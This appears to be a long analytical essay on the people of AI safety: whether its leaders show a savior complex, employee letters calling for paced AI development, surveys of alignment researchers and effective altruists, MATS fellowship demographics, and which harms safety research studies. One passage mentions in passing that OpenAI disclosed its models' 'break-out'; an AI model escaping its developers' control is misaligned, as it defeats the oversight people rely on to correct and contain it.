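The accusation fits best where people argue that a careful company must build dangerous AI before a careless one does. Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have. The company calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

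The bet succeeds only if four things are true. Powerful AI has to be coming whatever this one company does. Being at the frontier has to give the company real influence over how everyone else behaves. The company has to reduce the danger by more than it increases it by adding to the race. And it has to stay careful once billions of dollars depend on its being less careful. A modest person could believe the first three, which are claims about the world, but the fourth is about the company's own character, which founders are badly placed to judge.

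Many people in AI safety doubt the bet on safety-minded AI companies. Participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* described support for the leading AI companies as a mistake that they thought had helped start a race. One of them, Adam Gleave, called it "an open question" whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a harsher criticism of Anthropic, alleging that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier forward, then did so, and that they lobbied against strong regulation. It advises anyone thinking of joining Anthropic to treat it as a normal company in the race.

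Will Aldred describes how such a bet could go wrong without anyone lying. In a taxonomy he admits is something of a caricature, he imagines people who plan to gain influence first and then use it to reduce the risk of extinction. They never forget the goal, but they never reach the second step, because there is always more influence to gain and they can never be sure that the dangerous moment is close. To outsiders, they would look just like a group that had wanted power all along.

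Amodei has explicitly rejected the savior role. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that he is often put off by public figures in AI risk, and by company leaders, who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation." The essay is weak evidence either way, because Amodei was plainly thinking about how he would come across. He says in the same passage that AI companies should avoid sounding like propagandists. His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), was not noticeably less grand. It says humanity is entering "a rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species," though that sentence describes a test of the whole species.

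### People who want everyone to stop

A large part of the field wants nobody, not even people it trusts, to build such systems. *aog's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous insider, describes two especially influential clusters. One includes Yudkowsky's institute, the forum LessWrong, and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Its members think catastrophe is likely and focus on pausing or stopping AI development. The other includes Anthropic and the research groups Redwood and METR, and works on practical safety techniques for systems companies are already building.

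The careful-company argument therefore barely applies to the first cluster, which would shut the careful companies down too. A halt would also deprive many safety researchers of the systems they study. Campaigners can still enjoy being the heroes of a protest movement. Believing that everything depends on you can seem to excuse anything, but the movement's public record is reassuring on this point. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* linked one attack to the "doomer" canon. After that attack, PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns" what happened, along with all violence, intimidation and harassment.

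Employees of the AI companies have asked for outside control as well. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns publicly and asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A much larger group followed on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-out. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Willison (2026) later gave the number of signers as 1,324.

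The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with a third party to support it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains why they turned to the government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want neutral rules that bind all of them and a way to verify compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the world is in "a deadly race" and that nobody is willing to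 stop unilaterally.

People who believed that only they could be trusted with AI would have little reason to ask for this. Still, the letter is weaker evidence than it looks. It commits the signers to nothing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), so signing took little courage at those two companies. Many signers lead work on making AI more capable and are not safety researchers. The companies' experts would also probably help design the tools. The letter would be much stronger evidence if the same people accepted a limit that they had not written and that required them to give something up.

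Researchers who resigned have made a clearer sacrifice. Coxon gave up his place at Anthropic, where, by his account, staff believed that no rival would be as careful. His resignation is hard to reconcile with a belief that the right people must be the ones developing AI. A skeptic could answer that he exchanged an obscure role for a famous one, and the public record does not show whether the sacrifice or the fame mattered to him.

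### A personality test for alignment researchers

The only survey that comes near the question of character is *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which covered about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research and favors approaches it considers neglected. They posted a form on LessWrong and promised $40 to AI safety charities for each eligible response. Respondents answered standard questionnaires about personality and moral values, rated their agreement with claims about the field, and then predicted what the community as a whole would say.

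The respondents scored higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The gap was widest on neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry. They valued compassion highly and tradition little. Fewer than 15 percent had a strong taste for risk, and more than 70 percent were extremely patient on a test that asks people to choose between less money now and more later. This looks more like a group of conscientious worriers than would-be heroes, but people can be both, and none of the questionnaires that Berg and colleagues describe measures grandiosity or a sense of being chosen. The comparison with the general population is also rough, because Berg and colleagues took those scores from an earlier paper and most of their own respondents were under 30, an age at which personality scores tend to differ from those of older adults.

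Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and more than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Still, they were more hopeful of making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. About 18 percent of the sample, some 20 people, ran alignment organizations, and some of these leaders were extreme optimists by temperament. The leaders' self-image matters most because they decide what others work on.

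The most flattering descriptions are in the written answers. When asked to describe the typical alignment researcher, people mentioned high intelligence, "high agency," pragmatic altruism and excellent habits of reasoning. They also called the community small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarize these answers, then selected the points they considered most important, so the exact balance of praise and criticism is uncertain.

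Men made up 84 percent of the sample and outnumbered women about nine to one. The women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think the work requires a technical degree. They were more likely to want other disciplines involved. Berg and colleagues call these differences meaningful and suggest recruiting more women. But by those figures the sample included only about a dozen women, so a few different answers could have erased the gaps.

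Recruitment through LessWrong is the survey's largest weakness, because it favors people already attached to one part of the community. The answers are also more than two years old. Most respondents did not then expect AGI within five years, and many may have changed their minds since. Newer research has not filled the gap. The 2026 survey by Bo and colleagues covered research methods, not motives.

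### Why sincere fear looks like a savior complex

Hassan's reasoning shows why the question is so hard to settle. He had read a forecast that he took to mean a 1-in-13 chance of AI killing half of humanity, and he said a career in AI safety would "obviously" be worth it if it could change that to 1 in 13.1. That would lower the risk by only about six hundredths of a percentage point, and someone who hopes for no more than that is hardly claiming to save the world. But half of humanity is some four billion people, so the change would save more than two million lives on average, which makes him look like one of the most important people alive.

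Anyone who accepts such numbers has reasons to work very long hours, recruit friends, talk about saving the world and grow impatient with smaller problems. A person with a savior complex would do the same, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about motive from this behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of people with a savior complex would try to recruit their friends, and so would 90 percent of people who are simply frightened. An observer who first thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw someone recruiting, should raise the probability of a savior complex from 50 percent to just over 51.

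The strain on members' mental health is equally ambiguous. Hassan said that many effective altruists have mental health problems, and he compared their situation to believing that the whole world has cancer when nobody else believes it. People who sincerely believe in the danger would be expected to feel dread, but dread could also come from thinking that the outcome depends on oneself. Africa's warning about the intoxication of heroism shows that some members recognize the second possibility, but not how many are affected.

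Researchers who fear a catastrophe can be distinguished from those who want to be the one who prevents it by how they react when they turn out to be less needed. If a government or a rival group is better placed to do the work, or if evidence shows that AI is easier to control than expected, a frightened person should feel relieved and a would-be savior should feel threatened. Hassan seems to pass this test, at least in words. He said he hopes that people will one day tell the movement it was "overblowing the whole thing all along." But a willingness to suffer ridicule for humanity's sake is also part of the traditional picture of a savior, and a student has little to lose by expressing that hope.

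Researchers could ask people in the field about such situations in an anonymous survey. They might ask whether respondents would take a duller job that reduced the risk slightly more, or how they would feel if strangers solved the problem and got the credit. Few people will admit to vanity, so it would help to also ask respondents how their peers would answer, as Berg and colleagues did. But respondents can misjudge their peers. When Berg and colleagues asked which single quality makes a researcher most effective, respondents thought their peers would choose high intelligence about two and a half times as often as they actually did. People in the field may therefore overestimate one another's sense of destiny too.

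## Who works in AI safety and in AI ethics?

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers, so it is hard to check whether they are mostly white, well-off men. The main evidence is a large survey of effective altruists, the application records of one training program, and AE Studio's small survey of alignment researchers. For AI ethics, the most detailed figures come from software that guessed authors' gender and race from their names.

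### The effective altruists' own survey

Effective altruists surveyed their movement eight times between 2014 and 2024. The 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Among those who gave their gender, 68.8 percent were men, 26.3 percent were women, and 4.9 percent were non-binary or described themselves in some other way. Three-quarters of those who answered the question about race were white, and 10.3 percent were Asian. The median age was 31. Seventy percent leaned left politically, and 4.5 percent leaned right.

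Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 80 percent had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30 percent had attended one in the top 25. Respondents named Oxford most often, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. The 2024 questionnaire did not cover income, so these figures are the survey's closest measure of whether effective altruists are well-off. People with Oxford degrees are more likely to come from comfortable backgrounds, but not all of them do.

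About 34 percent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 percent in Britain, 32 percent elsewhere in Europe and 20 percent in the rest of the world. Low- and middle-income countries, where most people live, supplied only about 7 percent of the sample, and about half of that came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

The white share of the movement has fallen faster than the male share. Men made up 75.9 percent in 2014 and 67.9 percent in 2018, and their share has stayed between 66 and 71 percent since. The white share fell from 88.5 percent in 2017 to 75 percent in 2024. Women make up a larger proportion of people who joined recently than of people who joined long ago. This may be because the movement is recruiting more women, or because women leave sooner than men, so that few of the early ones remain to answer a survey.

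All these numbers depend on who chooses to respond. The organizers say nobody knows the true makeup of the movement, and they suspect less committed members are less likely to respond. About 40 percent fewer people responded in 2024 than in 2022, so some of the change between those years could come from a change in who answered.

### Why effective altruism is only a rough guide

Effective altruism and AI safety overlap, but many effective altruists don't work on AI safety. Respondents to the 2024 survey ranked both global health and AI risk near the top of their priorities. Only 18.5 percent gave research of any kind as their main way of doing good through their careers, and another 15 percent were earning money to donate. A safety researcher at an AI company or a government institute also need not be an effective altruist and may never have seen the survey.

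The EA Survey probably makes technical safety research look more gender-balanced than it is. Of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024, 84 percent were men, a much higher share than among effective altruists that year. One possible reason is that men in the EA Survey were more likely than women to choose research as their main career strategy, while women were more likely to choose communication or building up organizations and communities. A movement that is about a quarter women can therefore have a much smaller share of women in its laboratories. The race figures are harder to correct because there is no equally direct check on them.

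### How many are white men?

In 2022, Gebru called effective altruism an "overwhelmingly white male group." The survey's organizers report race and gender separately, so their percentages give only a possible range for the share of white men.

In the 2024 figures, 68.8 percent of respondents are men and 75 percent are white, so white men make up between 43.8 and 68.8 percent of respondents. The share is lowest if the 31.2 percent who are not men are all white, which leaves 43.8 of the 75 percentage points for white men. It is highest if every man is white. If men are as likely to be white as everyone else, the share is about 52 percent (0.688 × 0.75).

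The same arithmetic works for earlier years:

| Survey year | Men | White | Fewest possible white men | White men if the traits are unrelated | Most possible white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 71.8% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 63.5% | 71.8% |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 51.3% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 50.7% | 56.5% | 70.2% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 70.5% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 78.0% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
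| 2024 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 43.8% | 51.6% | 68.8% |

(The limits are approximate, because slightly different numbers of people answered the two questions.)

In 2022, when Gebru wrote, white men were probably about half of the respondents and at most two-thirds, so "overwhelmingly" is too strong. The word would have been easier to defend in 2017, when they were at least 60 percent. If her phrase is read as two separate claims, the 2022 respondents were arguably overwhelmingly white, at 78 percent, but not overwhelmingly male, since there were two men for every person who was not a man. The organizers offer to run further analyses on request, so they could probably provide the exact share of white men.

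The phrase may describe alignment researchers better. Men make up 84 percent of them, so if they were as white as effective altruists, which is only an assumption, between 59 and 75 percent would be white men. The phrase may also fit the people with the most influence. Gebru's argument was largely about who distributes the money, and a survey of ordinary members is poor evidence about donors.

### Applicants to an AI safety fellowship

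MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. Its records are useful because they cover people trying to enter AI safety itself, including those it turned away.

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks down applicants by gender for cohorts 7 to 10, the last of which ran in summer 2026. In the table, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, which the analyst had to estimate indirectly for cohorts 7 and 8. The women's share of applicants is based on people who gave a gender.

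| Cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24.4% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 845 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 700 | 29.3% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31.3% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort. It had been even lower for the winter 2023–24 program, which had 4.6 male applicants for every woman. Gender seems to make little difference to whether applicants pass. Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Across all four, 7.8 percent of women and 8.2 percent of men passed.

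Most of the imbalance therefore arises before anyone at MATS reads an application. The selection could still have been unfair. If women applied only when unusually well qualified, for example, equal pass rates would mean that MATS held them to a higher standard.

MATS also used cohort 10 to test a new selection process. Each research group had previously reviewed its own applicants, but this time MATS centralized the early stages and partly blinded the review. A language model screened about 2,200 applications and removed those that clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applicants' materials against set criteria, which for the largest technical track were research skills, technical ability and soft skills. About 600 applicants reached the last stage, where they chose particular mentors, who ranked them. About 120 received offers.

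Centralized review made no visible difference to the results by gender. Women did slightly better than men in cohort 9 and slightly worse in cohort 10. If the 430 women in cohort 10 had passed at the men's rate, about 36 would have got through instead of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because, according to the overview of the whole project, review was already partly centralized in cohort 9.

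That overview, MATS (2026), is dated May 10, 2026, and names no author. It is almost certainly internal work, because it draws on the program's own applications and mentor ratings and advises on how to select the next cohort. Wording such as "Saved to project memory" suggests that it was written with help from an AI coding tool. Insiders can use records that outsiders could not get, but nobody independent appears to have checked the results.

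MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a trend toward applicants with fewer formal qualifications and a growing share whose highest degree is a bachelor's. But its table shows that share falling from 44 percent in cohort 6 to 35 percent in cohort 10. The percentages for cohort 10 add up to only 75, so the table leaves out a quarter of that cohort. In cohort 9, whose figures look sound, only 2 percent of applicants had not been to college, and nearly two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate.

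The gender data also have gaps. Comparing the counts by gender with the number of completed applications shows that between 38 and 46 percent of each cohort has no gender recorded. The percentages in the table are about right if men and women were equally likely to leave the question blank, but nobody can tell whether they were. The race data are even less reliable because the groups are small, and so many cohort 9 applicants are missing that MATS draws no firm conclusion about race.

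Two other details help explain how a field's makeup can stay much the same without anyone intending it. A reference from an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, and the overview recommends pointing such references out to reviewers. That may well identify good researchers, but it also helps people who already know someone in the field. In winter 2023–24, there were also 12 men for every woman among mentors, compared with 4 for every woman among the fellows they taught. Mentors choose the projects, so their makeup probably affects the field's direction more than that of the applicants.

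### What male and female applicants want to study

MATS also compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programs who gave their gender. For each topic, it subtracted the percentage of women who were interested from the percentage of men. Men's interest exceeded women's by the most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of an AI model do. Women's interest exceeded men's by the most in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should control AI. A larger percentage of women than men were also interested in cooperative AI, which studies how to get AI systems to work well with one another and with people.

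A topic can interest a larger share of women than of men and still attract more men if the pool is mostly male. For example, if 30 percent of 500 men and 50 percent of 200 women want to work on governance, the would-be governance researchers are 150 men and 100 women.

MATS suggests that the gender split between interpretability and governance comes from education. Men make up roughly 80 percent of people in software engineering and physics, which lead naturally to interpretability, while women make up roughly 60 percent of people in the humanities, which lead more naturally to governance. If so, the split depends more on what men and women had already studied than on what they fear from AI. But people also choose their degrees partly according to what they care about, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

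### Who works in AI ethics?

The best-known people in AI ethics differ greatly in race and gender from those in AI safety. Women of color, including Gebru, Buolamwini, Latanya Sweeney, Abeba Birhane and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, made many of the founding contributions to AI ethics listed in *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, 2023). But the best-known people in a field may not be representative of everyone who works in it.

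Acuna and Liang (2021) make the fullest comparison in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*. They collected 381 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to 2020, and 14,179 papers from ten leading computer science conferences, most of them in AI. They trained a model to predict each author's gender and race from their name.

| | AI ethics conferences | Computer science conferences |
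|---|---|---|
| Male authors | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| White authors | 52% | 37.2% |
| Black authors | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Authorships from the United States | 74% | 42% |

AI ethics had a higher share of women than computer science but also, to Acuna and Liang's surprise, a higher share of white authors, which rose over the three years. The small difference in Black authorship could be due to chance. By the same arithmetic as before, white men made up between 20 and 52 percent of AI ethics authors, and about 35 percent if race and gender are unrelated. The corresponding estimate for the computer science conferences is about 29 percent. So AI ethics in those years probably had a smaller share of white men than effective altruism, but not a smaller share than mainstream AI research.

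Much of the racial difference comes from geography. Researchers in China accounted for 19 percent of authorships at the computer science conferences, but for only eight authorships in three years at the AI ethics conferences. A conference that draws mostly on American universities and companies will have a smaller share of Asian authors than one that also draws heavily on China, whatever its organizers' attitudes to race.

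These figures have serious weaknesses. Names are a poor guide to race, particularly in the United States, where many Black and white families share surnames, so the model may have misclassified some Black authors as white. It also cannot identify non-binary people. The data stop in 2020, before Gebru founded her institute and ChatGPT brought both fields to wide attention.

More recent research has not replaced the earlier evidence. Tafesse and colleagues attended FAccT, AIES and NeurIPS (the largest AI research conference) in 2022, and also interviewed and surveyed participants of color. They concluded that scholars of color had largely set the field's agenda but remained underrepresented at its conferences. One former FAccT organizer, who had worked to make the conference welcoming to Black and African researchers, still saw "very few people that look like me." The conferences had begun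 to collect more detailed data on who attended, which would be better evidence than attendees' names or observers' impressions.

FAccT is also small, drawing about 630 people in 2025 compared with about 26,400 at NeurIPS, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI. Even people inside the conference find its community hard to describe. In *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) invited the community to vote on what the conference should become. The 128 participants equaled about 6.5 percent of the members of FAccT's main online discussion channel, and Dudy and colleagues could not tell whether the participants were typical of the community.

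Authors may gradually supply better information themselves. In 2024 FAccT's program chairs recommended that authors include positionality statements, in which researchers describe how their backgrounds may affect their work. *Disclosure without Engagement*, by Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, found that the recommendation led to a dramatic increase in such statements. The statements record how people describe themselves, which software cannot infer from a name. They cannot replace a count, however, because authors choose whether to write one and what to put in it.

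Figures for ethics teams inside companies are especially hard to find. Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, describe the industry's diversity data as incomplete and fragmented, and expect it to get worse as American companies abandon their diversity programs. The figures companies have published usually cover the whole workforce. Microsoft, Google and Facebook, for example, each reported that less than 5 percent of their employees were Black between 2018 and 2020. These totals don't show who works on an ethics team of a few dozen people, or on a safety team.

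Who answers a survey depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited AI professionals largely through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI. About 61 percent of the 796 people who completed their survey were women, nearly three times the estimated share in the AI workforce. The alignment survey, which recruited through LessWrong, may instead understate the share of women.

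### How do both fields compare with the rest of AI?

Published estimates of women's share of AI jobs range from about a fifth to about a third, mostly because they count different people, as WomenTech Network points out in a guide to the statistics. One source may count someone who uses AI tools in marketing as an AI professional, while another may not. The newest figures come from LinkedIn. Women received 26 percent of US hires into jobs requiring AI skills in 2025, compared with half of hires into other jobs, according to Fortune (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that women hold 27 percent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 percent at other companies.

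| Group | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network, citing the AI Index |
| Authors at FAccT and AIES, 2018–2020 | about 32% | Acuna and Liang |
| Applicants to MATS, cohort 10, 2026 | 31.3% | MATS |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
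| Effective altruists, 2024 | 26.3% | EA Survey |
| New hires into AI jobs, United States, 2025 | 26% | Fortune |
| AI workforce, earlier estimate | 22% | Abdulsalam and colleagues |
| Authors at ten computer science conferences, 2018–2020 | about 21% | Acuna and Liang |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 9% | The AE Studio survey |

Effective altruists and applicants to MATS fall in the middle of this range. The alignment researchers are well below it, though they are less unusual when compared with people who publish technical research. *Computer Science Communities (2021)* found that women made up 10 to 20 percent of authors in AI and machine learning. That share is unlikely to have changed much, since Stanford HAI reports that the gender ratio among AI authors has barely moved in 15 years.

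AI safety is heavily male, but so is the rest of AI. This weakens one version of the critique. If most AI researchers are men and most of them do not spend their careers on human extinction, being male cannot be what sets safety researchers apart. It could still matter in combination with, for example, wealth or a particular kind of education.

Throughout the industry, leadership is more male than the workforce. According to LinkedIn, women hold 13 percent of top executive positions in AI at AI companies. CIO Dive reports that in 2025 women made up 20 percent of US hires into "head of AI" jobs and 18 percent of hires into the best-paid technical staff positions. The gap between mentors and fellows at MATS follows the same pattern. Degrees are also common across the industry. People with at least a bachelor's get 91 percent of AI jobs, so the MATS applicants' qualifications are fairly ordinary.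 The effective altruists' concentration in top-ranked universities may be more unusual, but this can't be checked against LinkedIn's figures because they don't include university rankings.

AI safety differs most from the rest of the field in its racial makeup, at least if effective altruists are representative of AI safety researchers. Three-quarters of effective altruists are white and about a tenth are Asian. At the ten computer science conferences, nearly half of the authors were Asian and little more than a third were white. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because those conferences attract researchers from around the world, while the EA Survey's respondents live mostly in Europe and North America.

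US data have less of that problem but are older. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*, 45 percent of US residents who earned doctorates in AI in 2019 were white, 22.4 percent were Asian, 3.2 percent were Hispanic and 2.4 percent were African American. These figures leave out most of the field's new researchers, since international students earned 64.3 percent of AI doctorates in North America that year.

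"Too white" can therefore mean two things. Compared with AI research as a whole, effective altruism most obviously lacks Asian people, as did AI ethics conferences when Acuna and Liang studied them. Compared with the American public, the most obvious shortage is of Black and Hispanic people, who are scarce in every part of AI. Stanford HAI reports that Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people remain underrepresented among computing faculty in the United States and Canada. A safety organization that hired in proportion to the field's new American doctorates would still have only two or three Black researchers in every hundred.

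## Does the makeup of AI safety decide which harms it studies?

Critics object to the makeup of AI safety mainly because they think it affects the work. If most researchers are men, and most of those men are white, a more mixed group might have worried about different dangers. Studies of published papers show that safety researchers hardly ever write about race. But nobody has shown that this is because of who the researchers are, and ordinary specialization could explain much of it.

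### The standpoint argument

The critics' claim that social position affects what people notice goes back to the 1980s, when feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it. A modest version of this claim is hard to dispute. Joy Buolamwini has said that she began testing face-analysis software after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A researcher whose face the program had detected would have had less reason to investigate.

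Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, applied the idea to AI safety in a June 2016 New York Times essay titled "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem." She described systems that already treated people unequally, including software that American courts used to predict who would commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica had found that the software wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. Crawford wrote that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a machine that might one day dominate humanity was perhaps the biggest threat. She argued that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate threats to deal with.

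Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People tend to notice dangers that have hurt them or people they know.
2. Today's AI systems mostly hurt people who have little power, many of whom are poor or not white.
3. Few AI safety researchers belong to those groups.
4. Safety researchers therefore overlook today's harms and look for threats that could reach them too, such as human extinction.

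The third step is broadly right, at least if safety researchers resemble effective altruists. The fourth step is the weakest. A man may overlook the harm done by faulty face-recognition programs because he has never suffered it, but that does not explain why he would devote his career to extinction risk instead of faster chips or better advertising.

The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege*, a first-person account of the alarm over AI, names pride as the missing motive. It says the men who panicked had "always been the smartest one on the block" and felt threatened by something that might be smarter, and that very few women reacted this way. The account relies on an impression rather than a count, and on a guess about other people's feelings.

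Silva and Oduro make a deeper version of the argument, using Sylvia Wynter's claim that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity itself. In Wynter's history, secular Europe stopped defining people by their relation to God and began to divide them into humans and subhumans, a division that colonizers used to justify slavery. Europeans also came to prize reason above everything else, and defined it in opposition to Black and Indigenous ways of knowing. By Wynter's reckoning, Silva and Oduro argue, anti-Blackness already counts as a catastrophe, because it reorganized the world's land, labor and capital to serve a small elite. (They also connect AI safety to eugenics, a charge the next section examines.)

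If Crawford is right that people notice what affects them, hiring different people should change what the field studies. If the problem is instead how the field defines safety, new recruits who accept that definition will study the same things as everyone else, whatever their background.

### "Extinction would kill everyone"

The usual reply is that an AI that killed everyone would kill people of every race. People debated the argument at length in October 2021, after several writers had attacked longtermism by linking it to racism and eugenics. David Manheim (2021) defended the movement in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, but conceded that a mostly white, Western and male group planning how to fix everything "should raise flags."

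A commenter named Halstead was not persuaded by the racism charge. He wrote that extinction would be bad for the many non-white people alive now, and for the many who might live later. His point about people alive now does not depend on longtermism. Most people alive today are not white, so most of the victims would not be white either.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had earlier written about bridging near-term and long-term concerns, agreed that the charge was overstated and said he did not consider longtermism racist. But he thought a wider range of people should help decide how to prevent extinction, and gave two imagined cases to show why. In one, a few very rich people, nearly all of them white, survive a disaster in bunkers, and the species continues though almost everyone else dies. In the other, the world does enough about climate change to save civilization but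 leaves most of the global South far worse off.

Halstead answered that these cases were hypothetical, and that anyone alleging racism should point to something longtermists had actually done. Manheim offered an example: many effective altruists had moved their money and careers from global health to longtermist causes, which left less for the world's poor. Halstead replied that this is a harm on balance only if future people count for less than present ones, and that if they count equally, ignoring them harms an enormous number of future non-white people. The two sides could not resolve this because they disagreed about how much future people matter, which facts about race could not settle.

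Manheim also objected that longtermists should not make such trades on other people's behalf, especially if most of humanity rejects their values. One participant responded that most people accepted slavery in 1500, and that reformers were right not to wait for a majority. One weakness of this comparison is that abolitionists were trying to free people who wanted to be free, while Manheim was worried about people who might object to what others do in their name.

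Halstead's reply is a good answer to the claim that preventing extinction benefits only white people, but it does not address the complaint about who is in charge. Suppose two plans would each halve the risk of extinction. Under one, governments license three companies to build advanced AI and let them keep the profits. Under the other, an international body owns the systems and shares the income. A poor country with no say in the choice would have good reason to care which plan was chosen, even though both would save the same number of lives.

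The reply also covers only extinction, but many AI disasters would ruin some people and spare others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent if everyone carries on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to civilization, a threshold far short of extinction. One of the risks they considered most severe was extreme concentration of power, which could leave a few people better off than ever.

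The same experts said that AI developers and governance bodies are mainly responsible for dealing with these risks, while users and other affected people are the most vulnerable to them. These are opinions, and they concern roles rather than race. But if the experts are right, the people who direct the response have less to lose than the people they are supposed to protect, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh's cases were meant to illustrate.

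### What ten conferences published

The most detailed evidence about what safety researchers study is a count that Silva and Oduro published in November 2026. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO) cover ethics and society.

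A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability and explanation of ordinary AI systems, or everything else. A second pass removed papers that only touched on ethics or safety, then recorded what the remaining papers studied, what evidence they used, and whether their abstracts mentioned race or harm to people.

Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from Wynter and stated what would contradict each. All three held. They expected research on racial harm to stay out of the conferences where safety research was growing, and safety researchers to measure models and seldom study people. They also expected researchers to describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety technique had caused it.

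| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Papers in all six years | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
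| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. Research on race did not share in that growth. Ethics papers that focus on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, only keeping pace with ethics papers as a whole. More than half of all race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 percent of the papers in the study.

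Of the eight safety papers that mention race, six do so only because race is a label in a dataset. The seventh presents a method for interpreting image generators and tests it on bias. The eighth draws on Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss how to control AGI.

### Is zero a surprising number?

Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 77 (1.8 percent) name Black communities. At the same rate, about 40 of the 2,182 safety papers would name them, but none do.

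The estimate of 40 is probably too high, because the two fields publish in different places. Of the 77 ethics papers that name Black communities, 43 appeared at the three ethics conferences, where authors write about race far more often. Only 63 safety papers appeared at those three conferences. At the seven machine learning and language conferences, 34 of about 2,780 ethics papers name Black communities, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,119 safety papers at those seven conferences would name them.

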